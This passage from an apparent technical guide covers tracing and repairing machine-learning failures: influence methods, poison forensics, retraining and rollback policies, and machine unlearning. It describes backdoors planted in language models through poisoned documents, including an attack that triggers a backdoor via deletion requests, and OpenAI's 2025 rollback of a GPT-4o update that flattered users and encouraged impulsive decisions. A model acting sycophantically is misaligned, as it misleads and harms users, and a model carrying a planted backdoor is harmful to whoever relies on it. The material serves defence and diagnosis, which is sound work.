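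Text search has been hard to outperform. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Chang and colleagues (2025), who found that TrackStar was worse than BM25 at retrieving passages that stated a fact. BM25 is a long-established search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite Ruis and colleagues (2025), who used a variant of K-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30–55% of cases.

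These studies didn't check whether the models had learned the facts from those documents. Sindlinger and colleagues made this kind of check by retraining. They trained one model with sentences that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction, and another after removing every such sentence they could find. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For each question, they calculated how much more each training sentence supported the right answer than a wrong one, and looked at the ten sentences with the largest difference.

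| Property | Example | Share of top ten with the property, best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars" | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Question word order | "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% | Lower |
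| Facts, Wikipedia | The same kind of fact | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC was the most consistent method, and gradient similarity was the weakest. The comparison on facts is unfair to BM25, a text search method, because the right and wrong answers differ only in a name, so BM25 searched for that name alone. It did much better when it ranked sentences by the right answer only. An engineer investigating a live failure may also have to rank by a single answer, since comparing answers requires knowing the correct one.

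Many of the sentences without the property were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten results mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Some results were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers had scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

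The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training data supported. After the researchers removed the supporting sentences and trained again, the new model failed on 261 of those facts but still produced about 400 correctly. It may have inferred these from related facts or general patterns, or the filter may have missed some wordings. In either case, deleting the obvious sources did not change the output for these facts, which matters for any attribution method.

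These were small models of the GPT-2 type, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, with only one random starting point for each amount of data. But other papers have reached similar conclusions. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effect of reweighting or removing a language model's data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could try several methods and report the one that supports the claim they want to make. This is a danger when the result is used to decide who is paid for data or who is blamed for a failure.

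### When records can replace one another

In the earlier backdoor example, 50 scripted accounts shared a combination of features that no genuine subscriber had. All 50 cancelled, so the model gave that combination a 100% risk of leaving. If any one account is removed, the other 49 still produce a prediction of 100%. Each account therefore has an exact leave-one-out effect of zero, although the 50 together cause the whole prediction. A better approximation of the Hessian can't help, because it would only bring the estimated effect closer to the exact one, which is zero.

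Data Shapley values handle this case correctly. If the model would have predicted 3% without the group, the group's effect is 97 percentage points, and each account gets 97/50 = 1.94 points. When accounts are added in a random order, only the first of the group changes the prediction, and each account has a one-in-50 chance of being first.

The attack with 540 accounts lowered the apparent leaving rate among light listeners from 30.8% to 10%. Each record has a small effect, and summing these effects underestimates the effect of removing all the records. In the one-parameter model above, the estimated shift from removing one record is 0.10/800, or 0.0125 percentage points. For 540 records, these estimates sum to 6.75 points, which gives a corrected rate of 16.75%. But removing all 540 raises the rate by 20.8 points, about three times as much, because each removal makes the remaining records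 count for more. The 180 genuine light listeners who renewed also have the same score as the scripted accounts, so no ranking by influence could separate them.

Backdoors in language models appear to need a minimum number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues found that 250 were enough in their experiments, but 100 were not. If an attacker plants 500, removing any one of them would probably make no measurable difference to the backdoor.

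### Poison forensics

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, therefore searched for groups. The filters described earlier screen data before anyone has seen a failure, whereas this method starts from one input that the model got wrong. It also needs the model and all its training data. The search gradually clears the innocent records:

1. For every training record, calculate how the last layer of the network would have to change to "forget" it, meaning to give every possible label the same probability.
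2. Divide the records into two clusters according to these changes.
3. Make a copy of the model forget one cluster by further training, while keeping what it learned from the rest. This approximate *unlearning* avoids training from scratch.
4. Measure the copy's loss on the failed input, using the wrong label as the target. If the loss has not risen, the model is at least as confident in the error without that cluster, so the cluster is innocent.
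5. Set the innocent cluster aside and divide the remaining records again. Stop when no further cluster can be cleared.

In one test on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used earlier, the model's average loss on the wrong label started at 0.09, or about 91% confidence in that label. After the model forgot an unpoisoned cluster, the loss fell to 0.02, or 98% confidence. After it forgot a poisoned cluster, the loss rose to 6.91, or 0.1% confidence. This gap is wide enough to tell the two kinds of cluster apart without measuring any single record's contribution.

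The researchers tried nine combinations of attack and dataset, covering photographs, faces and malware, with 1,000 failures in each. The method's precision was at least 98.4%, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned records. A search took between 2 minutes and 3.5 hours. An influence function scored below 69% on both measures on CIFAR-10. On the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, it had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

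The spectral filter described earlier also worked as a tracing tool on simple backdoors, with 95.3% precision on CIFAR-10, but its precision on a malware backdoor was 2.1%.

The poisoned records that Shan and colleagues' method missed mostly did little harm. In a test where the trigger was a pair of glasses, removing the missed photographs reduced the attack's success by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for the same number of poisoned photographs chosen at random. Attackers who tried to hide their records among clean ones mainly weakened their attack. In one face-recognition test, disguising the poison reduced the attack's success to 28%, while the method's precision was still 95.9%.

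Precision is especially important because the result may lead to an accusation. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 poisoned images, 99.5% precision means about 25 clean images were also wrongly identified as poisoned. Shan and colleagues also warn of a "false flag", an attack designed to make the search point to an innocent supplier. They recommend keeping reliable records of where data came from and having a person check the result before anyone acts on it.

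The method would not solve the churn case. Its first step uses only a record's features, so it always puts a scripted account and a genuine light listener with the same features in the same cluster. The shared payment card would be a better clue.

The method did less well in a later study. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, adapted it to *federated learning*, in which many participants train a shared model and send in updates instead of their data. The task was to identify the malicious participants, usually 20 out of 100. In 11 of 15 tests, the adapted method wrongly flagged at least 10% of the innocent participants. In the worst test, which had 40 participants, it wrongly flagged 12 of the 32 innocent ones and missed four of the eight attackers.

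FLForensics saves the shared model and the participants' updates at regular intervals during training. For each participant, it adds up how much the saved updates reduced the loss on the wrong label for the failed input. Innocent participants with many examples of that label also score highly, so the method calculates a second score using a random input with the same label. These participants score highly on both, attackers only on the first, and other innocent participants on neither.

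FLForensics accused at most 3.8% of innocent participants and found every attacker in 13 of the 15 tests. Saving the updates for CIFAR-10 took about 15 gigabytes. The comparison with an older method favours FLForensics because only FLForensics was designed for federated learning, but Jia and colleagues report that the older method also did less well on ordinary, centrally stored data when the data were unbalanced.

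### Three defects in a pre-training run

Retraining without suspect records is hardly an option when a single run takes months. *No Second Run* (SII and Xinxu AI, 2026), a report from November 2026, describes how a new team trained a language model with 30 billion parameters on 11.8 trillion tokens. Six data pipelines with more than 30 processing stages had produced 1,053 subsets of training data. The team first ran two pilots, which it stopped after 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. AI agents examined the pilot models' answers to greetings and common questions, and found three strange patterns:

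| What the model did | Where the agents traced it | What the team changed |
|---|---|---|
| Given the word "deepseek", it wrote something like a secret access key, then repeated a block of network settings until it ran out of space | Poorly cleaned configuration files in the collection of program code | The cleaning stage now removes such files |
| Asked to recommend a dinner, it set itself a multiple-choice question headed "Does this sentence make sense?" and solved it | Part of a public question-and-answer collection with a large number of these questions | Stricter filtering of synthetic (machine-written) data |
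| Given only the heading "New Example:", it wrote an endless series of nearly identical division problems | A pipeline that generated synthetic problems from prompts with too little variety | More varied prompts |

For each pattern, the agents wrote a detector and ran it on all 1,053 subsets. People then decided which matching subsets to investigate first. The agents traced those subsets back through their pipelines, inspected the intermediate data at each stage, and proposed a repair. People approved the repair or sent it back for revision.

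This method is closer to text search than to influence functions. It works well when a model copies its training data almost word for word, as happened here, and it leads the team to a stage they can repair rather than to a list of documents. It would be less useful for a behaviour with no recognisable wording, such as a slight preference for one company.

The evidence for the causes is that patterns in the output matched text in particular subsets, and that the team evaluated the model again after the repairs. However, the account of the three cases doesn't include how often each pattern appeared before and after the repairs. The average score on 22 benchmarks rose from 47.8 in the first pilot to 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run, all measured after 1 trillion tokens. But the team changed the data and the training settings together, and it doesn't attribute the gain to any single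 repair.

The team also reports completing five diagnoses in about a month, including one that traced advertisements in the output to low-quality web pages. It estimates that such work can take months without agents and shared records, but ran no comparison.

A stronger test would be to train two small models that differ only in whether their data include the suspect subset, and count how often each produces the pattern. If the pattern normally appears in 1% of answers, an unchanged model would give 300 answers without it only about 5% of the time, so 300 such answers would be good evidence that the pattern had become rarer. Small models may not copy the same text as large ones, though, so the team would still have to check the full model.

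## Retraining, rollback and removal of bad data

A repair that works for one cause of failure can do lasting damage if the cause was something else.

| Cause | Suitable repair | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome has become more or less common | Recalibrate the scores | Waiting weeks for outcomes in order to retrain |
| The relation of outcome to input has changed | Retrain on outcomes from after the change | Rolling back to a model that is even older |
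| A data fault | Fix the source and recompute the features | Retraining on the faulty data |
| Poisoning | Remove the records, block their source and rebuild the model | Retraining on everything, poison included |
| A bad release of code or of a model | Roll back | Keeping the release in service until someone finds the cause |

Another repair Naveed and colleagues list is to restrict what the system may do. The streaming service could stop sending discounts for a few days while engineers examine the join. This would cost little, and the engineers could still make any other repair afterwards.

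Label shift needs only a correction to the scores. If the share of subscribers who leave moves from π₀ to π₁, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). When the share doubles from 10% to 20%, all odds rise by a factor of 2.25. A light listener's risk goes from 31% to 50%, as in the earlier table, without any training.

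Retraining after concept drift requires new outcomes, and including old rows can make the new model's predictions wrong. In the podcast example, the risk for light listeners fell from 31% to 10%. A training set with three months from before the change and one from after it would contain 266 leavers among 1,040 light listeners, so the new model would predict 26%. Training on the latest month alone gives the correct 10%, but that estimate is based on only 26 leavers.

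### Retraining on a broken join

In the earlier example of a join that fails for half of subscribers, 14% of subscribers recorded as light listeners leave. The table compares the old model with one retrained on these data.

| | Predicted risk for recorded light listeners | Actual risk while the join is broken | Actual risk after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 31% | 14% | 31% |
| Model retrained on the faulty data | 14% | 14% | 31% |

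The retrained model seems to work at first. Its predictions match the outcomes and the alarms stop, so nobody has much reason to look for a broken join. Once somebody repairs the join, the model underestimates the risk of every genuine light listener by more than half. If the service sends discounts to anyone with a score above 20%, no genuine light listener will get one.

A safer order is to fix the join, recompute the features for the affected dates from the raw listening events, and replace the bad rows in the training data. The old model then works as it did before. The service needs a new model only if it has already trained one on the bad rows.

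### When retraining is worth its price

Retraining takes computing time and staff time, and every new model needs testing. It pays if

accuracy recovered × predictions over the new model's useful life × cost of an error > cost of retraining

Suppose the churn model has lost 2 points of accuracy because of a change that will last 90 days. The service waits 37 days for the first outcomes and another 10 to collect enough of them, which leaves 43 days in which a new model is useful. At 1,000 scores a day, it would avoid

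0.02 × 43,000 = 860 errors

If an error costs $2, that is worth $1,720. Retraining at $1,000 gains $720, and retraining at $3,000 loses $1,280.

This assumes that the team's diagnosis is right. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a broken join caused the fall. Suppose also that, once the join was repaired, a model trained on the faulty data would be 3 points less accurate than the old one for the 37 days before the team could detect the problem from outcomes. That would add 1,110 errors. The expected number of errors avoided drops to 0.7 × 860 − 0.3 × 1,110 = 269, worth $538, and retraining no longer pays even at $1,000. It is therefore worth spending an hour checking the join first. Teams that have estimates of repair gain can use them in place of the guesses in this calculation.

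### A careful policy against simple ones

Sadeghian and colleagues tested whether a system should follow this kind of caution automatically. Their policy, Retrain-Alert-Rollback (RAR), can keep the current model, retrain it, alert a person or return to the previous version. They score every policy by its net utility:

U = correct predictions − C_r·N_r − C_a·N_a − C_b·N_b

N_r, N_a and N_b are the numbers of retrainings, alerts and rollbacks, and each C is the number of prediction errors that one such event counts as. An alert counts as 5% of a retraining, and a rollback as 20%.

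RAR retrains only if three gates are open:

1. A drift detector has raised an alarm.
2. At least 70% of the records in the training window have labels.
3. The current model has lost a minimum amount of accuracy, 5 points by default.

If the detector fires but one of the other gates is closed, RAR sends an alert and leaves the model in place. A separate check screens the features for missing values, frozen values and sudden jumps, and stops records that fail it from reaching the detector.

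A new model then goes through a two-stage canary. It first serves 20% of the traffic until 300 of its predictions have labels, and then all of the traffic until 600 have. RAR rolls back if the new model does clearly worse than the old one, if it does worse than always guessing the most common outcome, or if the features become corrupt. To replace the old model permanently, the new one must also satisfy (a − b)/√(a + b) ≥ 1, where a is the number of cases only the new model gets right and b is the number only the old model gets right. For example, a = 40 and b = 30 give 1.20, which is enough for promotion, but a = 36 and b = 30 give 0.74, so the old model stays.

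Disagreement between the old and new models is not enough to justify a rollback. After a sharp change, a correct new model will disagree with an outdated one on almost every case, so a rule based on disagreement would throw away the best replacements.

After a rollback, RAR enters one of two hold states. If corrupt data caused the rollback, a *hard hold* prevents retraining for up to 5,000 records but ends early after 200 clean records in a row. If the new model was simply poor, a *soft hold* lasts 1,500 records, though RAR can end it early if accuracy collapses.

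All this takes time. With labels that arrive 800 records late, one full cycle is

(800 + 1,890) + (800 + 1,500) + (800 + 600) = 6,390 records

The first bracket covers the wait for training labels, and the other two cover the canary stages. A system can't finish adapting if the data change again before the total time has passed. The churn service would wait 37 days in each bracket, so the waits alone would take 111 days.

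The researchers ran RAR on 13 data streams. Eight were real public datasets covering electricity prices, forest cover, poker hands, flight delays, weather and three sets of insect-sensor readings. They made the other five by adding known changes or corruption to some of these eight. They compared RAR with six baselines: doing nothing, retraining every 2,700 records, retraining at every drift alarm, only sending alerts, retraining at every alarm with the canary, and retraining at an alarm only if the expected saving covered the cost of retraining.

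Their central hypothesis was that RAR would do better than the alternatives across the board, and it failed. When a retraining cost the same as one prediction error, retraining on a schedule or at every alarm had the best average result on every stream (on the poker data, which had no known drift, it tied with doing nothing). RAR beat the three simplest policies together (scheduled retraining, retraining at every alarm, and doing nothing) on only four streams, each within a limited range of prices:

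| Stream | Cost of a retraining, in errors |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices, with corruption followed by a real change | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover, with an added gradual change | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity prices, with an added sudden change | 237 to 961 |

Below each range, retraining costs so little that holding back only loses accuracy, and above it, not retraining is better. Four other streams had no such range, and on the remaining five, whether one existed depended on which records the canary happened to receive. The $1,000 retraining in the churn example costs as much as 500 errors, which is inside all four ranges. The baseline that weighed savings against price was harder to beat, doing better than RAR on 10 of the 13 streams at prices up to 10 errors and still on seven at 1,000.

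Surprisingly, removing the canary, and with it every rollback, raised net utility on 11 of the 13 streams at a penalty of one error per retraining. The canary had rejected many new models that would have helped, because a few hundred labelled cases are a poor guide to the next 10,000. But a penalty of one error is almost negligible. On the forest data, the canary prevented about 38 retrainings and lost about 14,200 units of utility, so it could raise net utility there only if the penalty were at least about 370 errors. Sadeghian and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties they had planned to test, from 0.1 to 5 errors, were far too low. They also judged the canary on predictions alone, whereas in a live service it can catch crashes and badly formatted answers within minutes, without any labels.

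RAR was also less accurate than retraining at every alarm on the stream designed to show the value of rollback. The researchers corrupted flight data subtly enough that the feature check caught only 0.5% of the bad records. RAR rolled back in 22 of 30 runs, but its predictions were right about 56% of the time, compared with 61% for retraining at every alarm and 54% for doing nothing. It trailed retraining by a similar margin on the original flight data, partly because it trained each new model on fewer records. Unlike the fault in the broken-join example, the corruption lasted until the end of the stream, so no repair ever made the retrained models wrong. The result is therefore weak evidence about faults that somebody later fixes.

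The hold states had mixed results. They made no difference on the stream the researchers had planned for them. On another stream, which the researchers built afterwards, a fixed pause of 5,000 records blocked retraining through a real change in all 30 runs, while the hard hold ended 146 records before the change. Accuracy was 67% with the hard hold and 62% with the fixed pause, but if the change had come 200 records earlier, both would have blocked retraining.

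A team that can retrain cheaply and gets prompt, trustworthy labels has good reason to start by retraining on a simple schedule or after a drift alarm. The study doesn't cover attackers, though, and automatic retraining lets them poison a model slowly. It also treats every error as equally serious. A team can't simply copy RAR's settings from the study either, because 10 of the 21 changes the researchers compared helped on one group of streams and hurt on another.

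### Rolling back before anyone knows the cause

A team can roll back a model without diagnosing the failure, as long as it has a previous version that worked. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such rollback. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing the user. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

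The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
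| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial served as a kind of canary release, but it was poorly suited to catching this fault. It relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the new training had rewarded the model for earning, so a model that flatters people would tend to pass.

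The release ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by 29 April, with paying users due to follow later that day.

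The sycophantic model was in full use for about three days before OpenAI started the rollback. OpenAI published its explanation on 2 May and still called it an early assessment. If it had waited to learn which change was responsible before rolling back, users would have had the bad model for at least several more days. The company has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases based on testers' judgement, even when the metrics look good.

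Rollback does not fix every failure. If a join is broken, the old model receives the same bad features as the new one. If behaviour has changed, the old model is more out of date than the new one. If an attacker has been adding poison slowly, the previous version is poisoned too. In the eight-month attack described earlier, going back one month would raise the predicted risk for light listeners only from 10% to 11.5%, when the true figure is 31%. Sadeghian and colleagues add that in fields such as credit and health care, an automatic rollback can silently restore a model that was replaced because of known flaws.

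### Machine unlearning

Recovering from poisoning requires a model that was never trained on the bad records. For the churn model, the service can delete the 540 scripted accounts and retrain in seconds, but a large language model is usually too expensive to retrain from scratch.

*Machine unlearning* tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data. Much of the research responds to privacy law, which in some places gives people a right to have their data deleted. The simplest method is to keep training on the remaining data in the hope that the model forgets the removed records. Another, *gradient ascent*, raises the model's loss L on the bad records. Ordinary training lowers the loss by changing the parameters θ by −η∇L, where η is a small step size, and gradient ascent changes them by +η∇L instead.

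*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight such methods under very favourable conditions. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned records and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. One model was an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The other was GPT-2, a small language model, which judged whether film reviews were positive. In most tests, 1.5% of the training data was poisoned.

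No method matched retraining across the attacks. Continued training on clean data worked well against poison meant to make a model worse in general, raising accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7% with 1,250 poisoned images. But it usually failed against attacks on chosen inputs, even when the model otherwise seemed to work normally. Gradient ascent reduced the effect of a targeted attack on the image model but not the one on GPT-2. Against general poisoning, it left the image model 10% accurate, no better than guessing among ten classes.

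The usual test of unlearning would have missed much of this. It checks whether the model still has an unusually low loss on the deleted records, and most methods passed. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore added invisible random noise to some training images, kept a copy of the noise, and measured whether the model's gradients still correlated with it after unlearning. On CIFAR-10, the correlation remained after every unlearning method.

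The researchers suggest two reasons, which they tested on simple linear models. Poisoned records move the parameters further than the same number of ordinary records, so reversing their effect takes more steps. They also move the parameters in directions that clean data hardly affect. The churn model's backdoor is an example, because no genuine subscriber has the trigger's combination of features.

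### Unlearning with an incomplete list

A team rarely has a complete list of the bad records. *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, a 2024 paper, found that when an attacker had manipulated 1% of the training data and 80% of the bad records were known, even retraining from scratch without them failed, because the new model learned the same behavior from the rest. This would be expected if a backdoor needs a certain number of examples rather than a certain share of the data. If an attacker plants 2,000 documents and a team finds 80% of them, 400 remain, which is more than the 250 that were enough for a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

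Engineers can sometimes remove the effects of bad data after identifying only some of it. In the same 2024 paper, Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the parameters that matter most for the bad records, removed a simple backdoor with only 10% of those records known. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) modified the method to handle outliers better and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on reversed labels and on backdoors, and found that success still depends heavily on the attack.

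Some newer methods don't need the original poisoned records at all. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, start from a small set of examples with the same kind of corruption. They train the model further on these, which makes the bad behaviour stronger, and then move the parameters the opposite way:

θ_repaired = θ − α(θ_worse − θ)

where α sets the size of the correction. This nearly eliminated backdoors with little loss of ability. But the team has to know what the corruption looks like, and for a hidden trigger that is the difficult part.

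Another way to remove an unknown backdoor is to plant a harmless one with a known trigger, hoping it displaces the original, and then unlearn the planted one. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this in 115 experiments on language-model agents. Planting erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and unlearning removed almost all of the rest. When the researchers installed several backdoors together, removing a known one also removed 52 of the 60 others. *BackFlush* (2026) also reports that adding and then removing extra data removes older backdoors, although its gradient-ascent version made the model less useful.

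These results are more hopeful than those of Pawelczyk and colleagues, but the two are reasonably consistent, because the newer methods train on examples that resemble the poison and clean data contain no such examples. However, the newer methods target backdoors. The scripted accounts in the churn example have no trigger, so there is nothing similar to plant. Eight of the 60 backdoors also survived, which is too many for a defender who cannot tell which ones they are.

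Attackers can also exploit unlearning. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes an attack in which some records plant a backdoor and others suppress it. After the model passes its checks, the attacker requests deletion of the suppressing records, and deleting them activates the backdoor. A service that accepts deletion requests should therefore retest the model after carrying them out.

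### What to store before anything goes wrong

The price of a repair depends largely on what the team has kept.

| Keep | Repair it makes cheap |
|---|---|
| Every released model, with its feature code and settings | Rollback |
| Raw events, with the time each one arrived | Recomputing features after a fault |
| The features behind each score | Retraining on what the model actually received |
| Every version of the training data, with the source of each record | Removing a supplier's or an attacker's records |
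| Checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) | Resuming from a point before the bad data |

Restoring an old model file without its feature code can be useless, because the model may expect payments in whole units when the pipeline now supplies cents. Raw events should be kept too, because a summary can't be corrected without them. If each event is stored with its arrival time, engineers can recompute a feature for 1 March using only the data the service had received by then.

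Storing the features usually takes little space. At 1,000 scores a day, with 76 features of eight bytes each, a year of data takes up about 220 megabytes.

Resuming from a checkpoint saves less work when developers shuffle their training data, as they usually do. If 250 poisoned documents are at random positions, the first will on average come 0.4% of the way through training, and nearly every checkpoint will come after it. If bad data instead first appear 70% of the way through, a team can resume from there and repeat only 30% of the work. Training on less trusted sources last would therefore make checkpoints more useful, although the order of the data also affects what the model learns.

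Sadeghian and colleagues recommend building version storage before automating any response, since a team without it can't roll back easily. They expect splitting live traffic for a canary release to be the hardest part to build. Automatic repair is further off. Eshun and colleagues compared eight commercial platforms using vendor documentation and found that the ones closest to repairing faults by themselves also required a company to run most of its work on that platform. One of them, Databricks' Genie ZeroOps, tests a proposed repair on a copy of the data and applies it only after a person approves. A smaller team can test repairs on a copy by hand if it has kept the data.

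Old dataset versions also hold personal data. When a subscriber asks for deletion, the service may have to remove her records from the archive as well as the live tables, so it needs an index of which versions contain each subscriber's records. The same index would let it find and remove the records of 540 scripted accounts.
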